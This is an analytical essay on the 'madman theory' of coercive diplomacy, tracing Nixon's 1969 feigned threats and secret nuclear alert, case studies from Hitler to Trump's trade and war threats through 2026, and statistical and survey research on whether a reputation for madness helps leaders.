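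Haldeman published this in 1978, with a co-author, while in prison for his part in the Watergate cover-up. The wording relies on his memory of a conversation ten years earlier, but there is better evidence for the idea itself. Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*, published a memo of a 1972 conversation between Kissinger and a Defense Department official. Kissinger told the official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that opponents would think "we might be 'crazy'".

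Ellsberg, whose 1959 lectures set out the theory, did not think Nixon had taken the idea from him. Nixon had a closer model in Dwight Eisenhower, under whom he had served as vice president. Eisenhower believed that he had helped to end the Korean War in 1953 by warning China, through the Indian prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. Nixon may have been copying a threat that was never made or had little effect. When State Department staff checked the story in 1965, they found no record of such a specific warning, and the National Security Archive considers other motives far more important to China's decision.

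### Hints, feints and a deadline

A week after the inauguration, Nixon and his advisers discussed military moves that might "jar" the North Vietnamese into concessions. Pentagon planners offered a list of real and feigned operations. One combined a visit to the Far East by experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with official hints that the war might soon involve more modern weapons. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, passed the list on but made clear that he saw more drawbacks than benefits, and Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous. In March, Kissinger sent Nixon a paper arguing that the Soviets should worry that the Americans were losing patience and "may get out of control".

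In April, Nixon ordered the navy to rehearse laying mines, so that Hanoi would think he was about to close the port of Haiphong. Aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise* practised in Subic Bay in the Philippines. Two US Senate investigators noticed and wanted to know why the navy had shipped 1,000 mines there, but there is no known sign that the ruse worried the North Vietnamese. By July, Nixon and Kissinger were considering actually mining the port.

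Nixon and Kissinger sent Moscow mixed messages. On 14 May, Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam if it came after "a fairly reasonable interval". On 12 July, he warned that if Hanoi kept obstructing the talks, the Americans would have to think about "other alternatives".

In his account of the July meeting, *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR A.F. Dobrynin*, Dobrynin (1969) told the Soviet leadership that such hints were, for the moment, mostly attempts to blackmail the Vietnamese and to some extent the Soviets. He added that Nixon might really resume bombing and that Moscow should be ready for it. But he described Nixon as a politician looking for a way out of the war that would get him re-elected, not as a madman.

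Kissinger had given Dobrynin little reason to think otherwise. He assured him that Nixon wanted above all to avoid a confrontation with the Soviet Union, and that the "other alternatives" would not harm the Soviet Union itself. He described Mao Zedong, not Nixon, as a leader whose actions defied rational logic and from whom anything could be expected.

The warnings to Hanoi were blunter. On 15 July, Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to tell the North Vietnamese that if there was no solution by 1 November, he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". Kissinger repeated the deadline to North Vietnamese negotiators in Paris in early August. Nixon also told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, "I don't make idle threats", probably expecting him to pass it on. Another warning may have been accidental. Kimball and Burr (2018) describe a July meeting where South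 Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, announced that Nixon was receiving advice to use a nuclear weapon against the North, though it is unclear who had told Thieu this.

Hanoi certainly received the main message. In late August, about a week before he died, Ho Chi Minh answered Nixon's letter and rejected his terms.

### Duck Hook

The measures Nixon had in mind were code-named Duck Hook. The plan began in July as a navy proposal to mine Haiphong, and Kissinger's staff later added bombing cities and industry. A paper from mid-September also included nuclear options. One was the "clean nuclear interdiction" of three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos, probably with small weapons that would produce little fallout, and another was a nuclear attack on two railway lines to China. Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, asked what the government would do if these measures failed.

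Nixon was therefore not simply bluffing when he set the deadline, although he had not decided how far to go. As he and Kissinger had arranged, he telephoned during Kissinger's meeting with Dobrynin on 27 September so that Kissinger could tell the ambassador that the train had left the station.

Nixon and Kissinger spoke again that afternoon, according to a surviving transcript headed *Telecon*. Kissinger reported that Hanoi had told Moscow about his August meeting in Paris, which he thought the North Vietnamese would not have done "if they weren't taking it seriously". He expected a concession within a month. This is weak evidence of fear in Hanoi, because Kissinger was guessing from Dobrynin's account of what the North Vietnamese had said, and they had apparently called the meeting their best conversation yet with the Americans.

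North Vietnam made no concession, and Nixon dropped Duck Hook in early October. The deadline passed without an attack, and on 3 November he gave a televised speech asking Americans to support his policy.

The television documentary *The Movement and the "Madman"* credits antiwar protesters with forcing Nixon to abandon the escalation. The first of two huge demonstrations was due on 15 October. In the *Telecon* transcript, Nixon worried about it, but his first thought was to attack sooner, so that he wouldn't seem to be reacting to "the rioting at home". Kissinger advised him to wait, because he saw a 10 per cent chance that Hanoi was about to make a move and an early attack would look like a trick. Nixon also feared that attacking in early November, shortly before the second demonstration, would provoke a massive reaction.

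Nixon also faced military objections that did not depend on the protests. On 8 October, Laird sent him a harsh critique of a similar plan by the military, warning that the campaign might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and that Hanoi could get by on its reserves and on imports overland. *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015), Burr and Kimball's book on the episode, lists Hanoi's defiance, dissent within the administration, the protests and fear of public opinion as causes. That explanation fits the documents better than protest alone. Nixon also made the decision before either demonstration took place, so if protesters stopped him, it was because of what he expected them to do.

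### The secret alert

Instead of carrying out Duck Hook, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert around the world. Kissinger asked the Pentagon for a plan to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert and report it to the Soviet leadership, which he hoped would then put pressure on Hanoi. The American public and America's allies were not supposed to notice. In the Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), Laird promised the president that the actions would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening".

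The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. Bombers stopped their training flights and stood ready on the ground, some units kept radio silence, and the navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. American warships gathered in the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan. A destroyer shadowed the *Svirsk*, a Soviet merchant ship bound for Haiphong, and used a small drone to film the crew as they noticed it.

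The last step, code-named Giant Lance, began on 27 October, when B-52 bombers took off with nuclear weapons on board. Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, describes 18 of them racing towards the Soviet border and flying for 18 hours. However, the orders that Burr and Kimball (2002) reproduced in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* assign the bombers to an orbit over eastern Alaska.

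A week into the alert, Laird's staff were still asking whether the Soviets or the North Vietnamese had noticed it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his briefing papers. Soviet sailors had certainly seen the American ships in the Gulf of Aden. On 21 October, two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned round and headed towards them, but a coup in nearby Somalia the same day could also explain the move.

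In *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), the CIA reviewed unusual Soviet and Chinese military activity and concluded that only one item, now redacted, seemed clearly related to the alert. Even this, it added, might have been a response to other American exercises or to tension in the Middle East. The agency saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no reaction in diplomacy or the press. A day later, in *Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969), the Defense Intelligence Agency noted a Soviet submarine in the Persian Gulf and assumed that the Soviets had begun studying film from a satellite that had come down on 25 October. The film could not have shown Giant Lance, which began two days later.

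Burr and Kimball searched the memoirs of Soviet officials and found no evidence that these officials knew of the alert. The alert also did not change Soviet policy on Vietnam or Hanoi's position at the Paris talks.

One Soviet document from those weeks does suggest that Nixon made an impression. Dobrynin had asked to see Nixon, which Kissinger took as a possible "big break" on Vietnam. After they met on 20 October, Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Nixon was so emotional about the war that he could not control himself even in front of a foreign ambassador. This report is the nearest thing in the Soviet record to a success for the madman strategy, though the bombers did nothing to bring it about.

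### Vietnam or China?

Historians still disagree about what the alert was for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians, with full access to the classified record, found "no definitive explanation". They thought Nixon may have wanted either to apply pressure over Vietnam or to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet troops on the border that year.

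Some evidence supports the second reading. American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. In the *Telecon* transcript, Kissinger recounts telling Dobrynin that, as a historian, he thought the Soviets were considering such an attack. He later wrote in his memoirs that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against China, which may refer to the alert.

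The case that Vietnam was the motive is stronger, because it rests on papers written at the time by people close to the decision. Haldeman noted in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The diary is a much better source than the memoir, because he wrote the entry during the alert. A Duck Hook paper from the summer had already proposed raising the readiness of nuclear forces. The date in Kissinger's request, 1 November, was Nixon's deadline for Hanoi. Kissinger and his deputy also insisted on shadowing ships bound for Haiphong after the military had dropped the idea to save money. It is hard to see how shadowing those ships would protect China.

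More than 35 years later, Kissinger told Suri over lunch that the purpose had been to back up earlier threats and push the Soviets for help in Vietnam, though he denied there had ever been a madman theory. China may have been another reason. Soviet documents cannot rule it out, because Dobrynin's reports mention China less often than Kissinger's do, as Kissinger points out in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*.

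Even General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Laird on 6 November that he could hardly judge the operation's success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". A Soviet analyst who noticed the grounded bombers and radio silence would have been even less likely to connect them with the Paris peace talks.

### The risk of an accident

Sagan and Suri wrote in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that the operation "produced the worst of all worlds" because it was both dangerous and ineffective.

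The bomber flights were the most obvious danger. The United States had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock from 1961 until 1968. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), it finally stopped after a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed at Thule in Greenland, where the bombs' conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium over a large area. Giant Lance put armed bombers back in the air less than two years later. They had to refuel in flight, and a small error could have caused a collision with a tanker loaded with jet fuel.

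The Soviets could also have misunderstood the alert. The Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, an annual exercise in which commanders around the world practised the procedures for nuclear war. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons, connect it with the real movements of American forces, and conclude that an attack was coming. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird confined the exercise to officials in the Washington area. According to the CIA, the Soviets knew about High Heels anyway.

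The White House also did not fully control its forces. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes officials and commanders who resisted or ignored some of Nixon's orders and carried out others more vigorously than he had asked, depending on what suited their own organisations.

Nothing went wrong, and Kissinger maintained that he had meant the operation to be safe. Planners took precautions, such as deciding against extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because the flights might cause an incident. But such precautions also made the alert less alarming to observers. In Schelling's account of risky threats, the target gives way because it can see that events might get out of hand. The Americans ran some of that risk in October 1969, but the Soviet leaders apparently did not see it, so it could not have put pressure on them.

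### Missed, disbelieved or resisted

Nixon's strategy might have failed because his opponents missed the signals, did not believe them, or believed them and held out anyway. The reason seems to differ between the alert and the spoken warnings, and between Moscow and Hanoi.

Soviet leaders probably did not understand the alert's purpose, if they heard of it at all. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how they would have treated a president they thought was mad. It does show how hard it is to frighten one government while hiding the signal from everyone else and taking care not to provoke a war.

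Moscow did hear the spoken threats and took them half seriously, as Dobrynin's July report shows. But the threatened bombing would have hit North Vietnam, and Kissinger had promised that the Soviet Union would not suffer. A more convincing display of rage might have changed little, especially if the Soviets lacked the power to make Hanoi settle.

Hanoi's reasoning is the hardest to recover, because no North Vietnamese record of how its leaders judged the ultimatum has come to light. They had reason to doubt it. Nixon was withdrawing troops and cutting the draft, and he cited both steps himself when he agreed with Kissinger in September that a slower strategy could not work. But Hanoi might have refused even if it had believed the threat. It had already endured more than three years of American bombing, and it could have lost the war by withdrawing its army from the South. In Ellsberg's arithmetic,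 if a target values unpunished refusal at 100, complying at minus 800 and punished refusal at minus 900, the critical risk is 90 per cent, meaning that it will refuse unless it thinks punishment at least that likely. Such a target would resist a blackmailer who seemed 50 per cent likely to carry out the threat, let alone one who seemed 1 per cent likely to do anything.

The episode is therefore poor evidence that a reputation for madness is worthless, since Nixon never clearly acquired one. It is stronger evidence against the assumption that a leader can acquire one when he chooses. Nixon had the world's most powerful armed forces to help him seem mad, yet in July 1969 the ambassador who watched him most closely still described him as a politician thinking about re-election. The ambassador did not report that Nixon had trouble controlling himself until October, less than two weeks before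 Nixon let his own deadline pass.

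## Other leaders who were thought mad, from Hitler to Trump

Nixon probably never convinced his opponents that he was mad. Other leaders have had that reputation, often without seeking it. McManus studied four of them, one for each of her four types, to see whether the reputation helped. She looked at what their opponents wrote in cabinet papers, cables and memoirs.

### Hitler over the Sudetenland

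In September 1938, Hitler demanded the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia and threatened to invade. British officials had been calling him mad for some time. On 3 September the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man, "and he is half mad". Officials were alarmed by what Hitler wanted. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, wrote that his "sense of values is so abnormal that argument seems powerless". They did not mean that he was unable to calculate, and after meeting him Chamberlain told the cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". Chamberlain was certain that refusing Hitler meant war.

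That certainty could have been a reason to fight at once, before Germany grew stronger. Hitler countered this by assuring Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain told his closest colleagues that he believed it. McManus thinks Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust to win their approval, but if so, he must have thought they cared whether Hitler would stop there. Britain and France gave way at the end of the month.

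Hitler's obsession was real, but he pretended that it had a limit. The pretence lasted less than six months, until German troops marched into Prague in March 1939. The case supports McManus's view that a fanatic's threats work best alongside a believable assurance. It gives little reason to think that a sane leader would gain by acting mad.

### Khrushchev over Berlin

In November 1958, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened that within six months he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending American, British and French rights of military access to West Berlin. The three governments would have to leave the city or risk a war.

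Few Western officials thought Khrushchev wanted that war. Sir Patrick Reilly, the British ambassador in Moscow, described him as a normal man with a normal family life, who had lost a son in the Second World War. Officials worried instead about his temper. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had said in 1956 that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and quite capable of acting without thinking of the consequences. After the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, visited Moscow in early 1959, Reilly warned that firmness over Berlin might provoke a "wild emotional reaction". Almost nobody expected Khrushchev to attack unprovoked, so a concession looked safe, and the British government wanted to recognise East Germany and negotiate new terms of access.

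The Americans were more sceptical. A State Department report in March 1959 argued that Khrushchev's mood swings were strategic. Nixon, then vice president, met Khrushchev in Moscow that July and also concluded that he was putting on an act, ten years before trying something similar himself. The Americans still took the danger seriously and discussed military plans throughout the crisis. But President Eisenhower believed that backing down would gravely damage his country's position, and he accepted some risk of war. Khrushchev disavowed the ultimatum in September 1959.

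The British and the Americans had seen Khrushchev throw much the same tantrums. In Ellsberg's terms, the British had a lower critical risk, so a modest chance of an outburst was enough to sway them but not Eisenhower, whose consent Khrushchev needed.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann judged the strategy more harshly in their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. According to McManus, they found that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Her own evidence on Khrushchev is slightly more favourable to the strategy, since the British were worried enough to want concessions, but Khrushchev still did not get what he wanted.

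### Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush

In November 2002, British defence intelligence drew up a psychological profile of Saddam Hussein. Its analysts called him "a judicious political calculator" who was "by no means irrational", but also a risk-taker with a distorted view of costs and benefits. They thought he wanted to expand his power and modelled himself on Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin, who had both captured Jerusalem.

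President George W. Bush called Saddam a "madman" and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box". McManus argues that this belief affected the decision to invade in several ways. Officials thought a man of boundless ambition was probably building weapons of mass destruction and would be impossible to deter once he had them. Even without such weapons, they expected him to support terrorists and threaten his neighbours until the United States had to fight him. Saddam let weapons inspectors back into Iraq in late 2002, but the United States still invaded in March 2003.

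Bill Clinton's administration had seen Saddam differently. Its intelligence analysts judged that he cared most about his regime's survival and noted that threats had deterred him before, so Clinton relied on containment. A leader's reputation for madness evidently depends on who judges him as well as on what he does.

McManus mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the administration's interventionist ideology as causes of the war alongside the belief. The evidence also warrants some caution, because much of it comes from memoirs in which former officials were defending an invasion justified by weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

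### Qaddafi against Reagan

Ronald Reagan publicly called the Libyan leader Muammar al-Qaddafi the "mad dog of the Middle East". American officials had wondered since the 1970s whether Qaddafi was losing touch with reality. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, repeated rumours that a venereal disease gave him bouts of madness, and a press leak suggested that the CIA thought he took hallucinogens. The agency judged him "not controllable".

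If nothing could influence Qaddafi, there was no point in bargaining with him. In April 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin discotheque, American aircraft attacked military and terrorism-related sites in Libya, including a barracks that contained his home. The White House had prepared a statement in case he died, calling his death "a fortunate by-product of our act of self-defense". Reagan said the raid would give Qaddafi reasons to change his behaviour, which makes sense only if Qaddafi could weigh consequences. McManus doubts that changing his behaviour was a serious aim, because the memoirs of senior officials show no real discussion of how Qaddafi would react.

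Qaddafi's reputation for madness nearly got him killed in 1986, but he ruled for another 25 years. In the early 2000s he gave up terrorism and his weapons programmes in exchange for better relations with the West, which suggests that he was more open to incentives than Reagan's officials had believed.

### What else could explain the four outcomes

The outcomes match McManus's predictions. Hitler's obsession helped him, Khrushchev's temper helped a little, and the other two leaders were hurt by seeming dangerous to everyone. She presents the cases only as a test of whether her theory is plausible. Other factors also affected each outcome, and she warns against inferring that a given kind of madness automatically produces a given result. She had few cases to choose from and picked these because they were famous and well documented. All four leaders were dictators.

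Military strength is the most serious rival explanation. Germany and the Soviet Union could have inflicted terrible losses on their opponents, while Iraq and Libya could not. McManus replies that strength might not have protected Saddam, because the Americans attacked him partly to stop him becoming stronger. This reply is less convincing for Libya, since it is hard to imagine Reagan bombing Qaddafi's home if Qaddafi had had nuclear weapons.

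### Trump's praise of unpredictability

Donald Trump has recommended unpredictability more openly than any of these leaders. As a candidate in March 2016, he told *The New York Times* that "we need unpredictability" and that he did not want other countries to know what he was thinking. In March 2018, he joked at a dinner that the risk of dealing with a madman was the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's problem.

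The news site Axios reported a more practical example in October 2017. Trump's trade negotiator, Robert Lighthizer, planned to give South Korea 30 days to make concessions on its trade agreement with the United States. Trump told him to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". In 2018 South Korea agreed to limit its steel exports, let the United States keep its tariff on pickup trucks for another 20 years, and admit twice as many cars built to American safety standards. Defenders of the strategy can point to this episode, though the concession on cars was worth little because American carmakers were not close to filling the old quota. The Koreans could also believe the threat without thinking Trump mad, since he had long said he disliked the agreement.

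McManus wrote in 2019 that a reputation for madness could help Trump against Iran and North Korea, as long as he both showed that his volatility had limits and cooperated with countries that made concessions. She also advised him to stop praising the strategy in public, since it works only if opponents think the madness is real.

### North Korea, 2017 to 2019

Trump wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. In August 2017 he promised "fire and fury" if it kept threatening the United States, and in September he told the United Nations that he might have to "totally destroy" the country. Kim Jong Un called him "mentally deranged" and in November tested a missile that could probably reach any American city.

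Early the next year, Kim opened talks with South Korea. He also paused his nuclear and long-range missile tests, and on 12 June 2018 he met Trump in Singapore. Kim promised to work towards the "complete denuclearisation" of the Korean peninsula, without a timetable, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. On 15 February 2019, Trump recalled that people had called his approach "crazy" and said that it had got North Korea to negotiate when nobody else could. Less than two weeks later, a second summit in Hanoi ended without a deal because the two leaders could not agree on how much sanctions relief Kim should get for closing his main nuclear complex. Further talks failed that October, and North Korea kept its weapons.

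The threats may have helped bring about the meetings and the pause in testing. But Kim also had tighter sanctions to escape, a South Korean president eager to talk to him, and a newly tested missile that let him negotiate from strength. He made no irreversible concessions on the main demand.

### Tariffs in 2025

In his second term, Trump made most of his threats about trade. On 2 April 2025 he announced tariffs on nearly every country. A week later, after markets fell sharply, he suspended the higher rates for every country except China. The Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong soon coined the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

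China retaliated. By mid-April the American tariff on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese tariff on American goods 125 per cent, and China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. On 12 May, both governments cut their rates by 115 percentage points for 90 days.

The European Union conceded more. In July, Trump threatened it with a 30 per cent tariff from 1 August. The EU had prepared retaliation but did not use it. On 27 July it accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports, promised to buy more American energy, and agreed to drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. Trump's supporters saw a rich and powerful partner accepting terms it would have rejected a year earlier. Trump threatened both China and Europe, so his temperament cannot explain why they responded so differently. China's dominance in rare earths and Europe's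 dependence on American military protection are more likely explanations.

### Iran in 2026

Trump went to war with Iran in early 2026. During the war he threatened in a post that "a whole civilization will die tonight" (quoted in Kluth, 2026, *The Iran war is all about psychology*). On 8 June he said that the United States held "all the cards" because it had defeated Iran militarily, but Brewer (2026) observes in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest* that the country was struggling to turn its military superiority into the terms it wanted.

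The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire and an interim deal in June. As high-level talks opened in Switzerland a few days later, Iran announced that it had again closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and Trump repeated his threats to resume attacks, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran talks continue amid Hormuz closure and Trump threats* (2026). Iranian officials found his threats so hard to interpret that they consulted psychologists, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by i24NEWS in *Baffled by online threats, Iran hired psychologists to decode Trump's negotiation tactics* (2026). Trump had therefore succeeded in seeming unpredictable to them.

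It is less clear what he gained. In July the United States demanded that Iran publicly promise to stop attacking ships and keep the strait open without tolls, The Straits Times reported in *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026). Trump had declared on 10 July that the ceasefire was over, though talks would continue. On 13 July he announced that he would charge ships a 20 per cent toll, but he dropped the idea the next day, according to Raw Story's *'Madman' Trump alarms expert after backing down from 'infelicitous' threat* (2026). By October, the Associated Press, in *For Trump, results have often revealed the art of no deal* (2026), judged that the ceasefire had "quickly fizzled" and that Trump had been wrong to say Iran was desperate for a deal.

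But White House spokesman Kush Desai credited Trump with the ceasefire and the lower energy prices that followed, as Weissert reported in *Trump embraces 'Great Equivocator' role sending mixed signals that vex markets* (2026). Former aides told Weissert that Trump values "optionality", meaning he keeps several courses open so he can change direction quickly. Desai spoke at the start of July, however, and Trump ended the ceasefire within days.

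Iran was also an unusual target. The war had already killed its supreme leader, and his successor had vowed revenge. A threat of further bombing gives a target less reason to comply when it has already been bombed and may be bombed again whatever it does.

### The break with Canada

By August 2026, Canada had made some offers in response to American pressure. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, said he had been willing to drop Canada's remaining retaliatory tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars if the United States cut its own substantially, and to encourage the provinces to sell American alcohol again. On 19 August, officials on both sides sounded close to a compromise.

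Two days later the talks collapsed. Carney said the Americans had added last-minute terms that reduced the tariff relief for Canadian-made vehicles, restricted Canada's trade deals with other countries, and weakened protections for its language and culture. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said Canada had turned down better terms than any other country had, and that the United States was responding to a year of Canadian retaliation. The Associated Press gave both accounts in *'You’re at war when you get attacked'* (2026). The United States then imposed a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, roughly 5 per cent of its annual imports from Canada.

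Canada matched the tariffs. In his *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Canada-U.S. trade negotiations* (2026), Carney wrote that the late changes "called into question the reliability of any deal". His complaint was about assurance, because he believed Trump would impose the tariffs but doubted that a concession would end the demands. The Canadian columnist Andrew Coyne had made this argument a week earlier, in an interview that Hislop quotes in *Carney Ends Trade Talks as Trump Moves the Goalposts* (2026). If "you lose no matter what you do", Coyne said, you might as well do what you think best for the country, because nobody can predict or shape Trump's response. McManus had predicted this reaction to a leader who seems erratic about everything.

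Trump then threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 per cent from 1 January 2027. Canada's retaliation took effect in September, and on 29 September the United States banned imports of some Canadian alcohol, motorcycles and dairy products.

Talks later resumed, but the two governments had not reached a deal by 2 December. That day, Percival (2026) reported in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* that Canadian officials hoped to reach a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The tariffs, retaliation and import bans were still in force, though Trump had not signed an order for the higher car tariff. Greer had conceded in November that a deal would need "something that accommodates Canada as well".

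Canada's behaviour that autumn gives Trump's defenders some support. *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026) reports that on 19 November Canada's negotiators argued in private for an early deal, to avoid the economic pain of waiting out the rest of Trump's term. The chief negotiator, Janice Charette, said that "we have to take seriously everything President Trump says" and admitted that a full return to tariff-free trade might be out of reach. It is difficult to credit the escalation with that concession, however, because Canada had largely accepted it before the break. In his August statement, Carney had already ruled out a return to the old relationship and described America as "charging for access to its vast market".

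### Why the Trump record is hard to read

The United States has enormous economic and military power, so a calm president who threatened the same tariffs might have won the same concessions. No single episode can show how much volatility adds, because that requires comparing volatile and steady leaders who made similar threats from similar positions.

Trump also deals with the same governments repeatedly. The next target is more likely to believe his threat if he carried out earlier ones, and has a reason to wait if he dropped them. Repeated dealings also make it harder to tell why a target refuses. Canada may have retaliated because it doubted that Trump would hold out, or because it expected more demands and wanted to discourage them, like the chain store that fights its early rivals.

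Trump's intentions are the hardest part to judge. Deepak Malhotra, who teaches negotiation at Harvard Business School, told Weissert that he finds the "optionality" explanation implausible. In *It's a Mad World* (2026), the political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff asks why Trump would start a trade war with a close ally during a shooting war with Iran, when inflation was already a problem. He answers that leaders also care about status, grievances and their legacy, which researchers find much harder to measure than money or power. Without knowing what Trump wanted from Canada, nobody can say whether he failed to get it. The August breakdown was a setback if he wanted a better trade agreement, but if he wanted the tariffs themselves, he got them, and no Canadian concession would have prevented them.

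## Statistics on leaders' reputations and survey experiments

Famous cases like Hitler and Khrushchev can show how a reputation for madness affected one crisis, but not how often such a reputation helps. That requires studying many leaders, including obscure ones, and measuring how mad each seemed to others. McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, built such a measure and used it for the first large statistical test of the madman strategy. Other researchers have since used survey experiments, which let them choose how mad a leader appears. The experiments support the strategy more than the statistics do, but also suggest that voters dislike it.

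### Counting the word "crazy"

Nobody can ask every government what it privately thinks of every foreign leader, so McManus measured how often news reports called each leader crazy, insane, irrational or something similar. She gave leaders yearly scores from 1986 to 2010. Most leaders scored zero and a few scored very high, so she divided the scores above zero into two groups, counting the top 15 per cent as a strong reputation for madness and the rest as a slight one.

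Saddam Hussein, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Kim Jong Il of North Korea all had strong reputations for madness. Abdalá Bucaram has the highest score. Ecuador's congress removed him from the presidency for mental incapacity in 1997, after six months in office. George W. Bush, Tony Blair and the Australian prime minister John Howard had slight reputations in several years, so a slight reputation may mean only that a few journalists had called the leader mad.

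In *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, Campbell-Seremetis (2020) objects that such counts cannot separate what the media say from what decision-makers believe. A columnist may call a president crazy over his economic policy while neighbouring governments consider him shrewd. McManus partly addressed this by repeating her analysis without words that journalists had used outside foreign policy, and her main conclusions hardly changed. But she still had no direct evidence of what the leaders' opponents thought.

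### Being challenged and being resisted

The outcomes come from records of militarised disputes between states, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. McManus first asked whether other states were more or less likely to start a dispute with a leader who seemed mad. Ellsberg and Schelling both thought that apparent madness could protect a leader from threats, which implies that opponents should start fewer disputes with him. She then asked whether, once a dispute had begun, the target responded with a threat or force of its own. If madness makes threats more frightening, targets should respond less often.

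After the article appeared in 2019, McManus found that she had miscoded the relative military strength of the two sides, and she published corrected results the next year. Her models express effects on a scale that is hard to read directly. Starting from the average rates in her data, the corrected estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Event | No reputation for madness | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
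|---|---|---|---|
| Another state starts a dispute with the leader in a given year | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6% |
| The target answers a dispute that the leader starts | 42% | 35% | 59% |
| The leader answers a dispute that another state starts | 42% | 34% | 22% |

The 35 and 34 per cent figures are too uncertain to distinguish from 42 per cent. The other differences are statistically significant.

Leaders who seemed very mad were therefore much more likely to face a challenge, contrary to what Ellsberg and Schelling expected. This is the article's firmest result, and it holds in nearly all of the alternative versions that McManus tried. When challenged, these leaders responded only about half as often as others, so a challenger who had studied their record would have had little reason to fear a wild response.

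The finding that targets resist mad challengers is much less secure. Only about 15 of the 759 disputes (2 per cent) began with a challenge from a leader with a strong reputation for madness. The effect disappears if reputation is averaged over five or ten years instead of one. It also disappears in disputes where the challenger wanted to change something, such as a border or a policy. Those disputes are the closest to what Nixon was attempting in 1969, so the statistics provide little evidence about whether a leader with a strong reputation for madness can extract a concession.

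An earlier version of the research, *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage* (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017), found the opposite pattern. It used news reports from 1986 to 2005 and included the words "unpredictable" and "erratic". Targets answered 43 per cent of the time when the challenger seemed "really mad" and 57 per cent of the time when he seemed sane. The extra words may explain part of the reversal, because an unpredictable leader need not seem insane, but the period and the cut-off for a strong reputation also differed.

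In the same early study, targets responded less often to the "really mad" leaders, but those leaders were about two-thirds less likely than others to win. Winning meant that the other side clearly yielded or the situation changed in the leader's favour. A government that ignores a provocation has not necessarily conceded anything, so whether a target responds is a poor guide to whether a threat succeeds.

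### When a slight reputation helped

McManus did find that a slight reputation for madness seemed to help one group of challengers, those with less than about 40 per cent of the two states' combined military capabilities, by making the target less likely to answer. For a challenger with 20 per cent, for example, it lowers a 42 per cent chance of an answer to about 15 per cent in the corrected estimates. A strong reputation did the most harm to powerful challengers. For one with 80 per cent of the capabilities, it raises the same 42 per cent chance to about 68 per cent.

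Her explanation is that powerful leaders find it harder to give assurances. A weak leader can do less with a concession, and the target can give way on a small matter without much harm. She concludes that the main beneficiaries are "militarily weak leaders who are perceived as only slightly mad".

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with her four case studies, in which leaders of powerful states did better than leaders of weak ones. But the cases were major crises, while most of the disputes in the data were much smaller.

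A slight reputation for madness has another drawback for weak leaders. They may get away with more provocations, but they should also expect to face more. If a potential challenger holds 80 per cent of the two states' capabilities, the estimates imply that a slight reputation raises the yearly chance of a challenge from 0.7 to about 1.9 per cent. If the challenger holds only 20 per cent, the chance barely changes. McManus acknowledged that this does not fit her explanation, under which a reputation for madness should provoke more challenges against strong leaders.

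### Mad leaders or leaders at war?

People often call a leader mad because he is already in a conflict. A government preparing to attack him also has reason to call him mad, since a war against a madman is easier to justify. The statistics could therefore reflect conflict causing the reputation rather than the reputation causing conflict. To guard against this, McManus used each leader's reputation from the previous year, controlled for how many disputes each side had recently started, and repeated the analysis without quotations and without American news sources.

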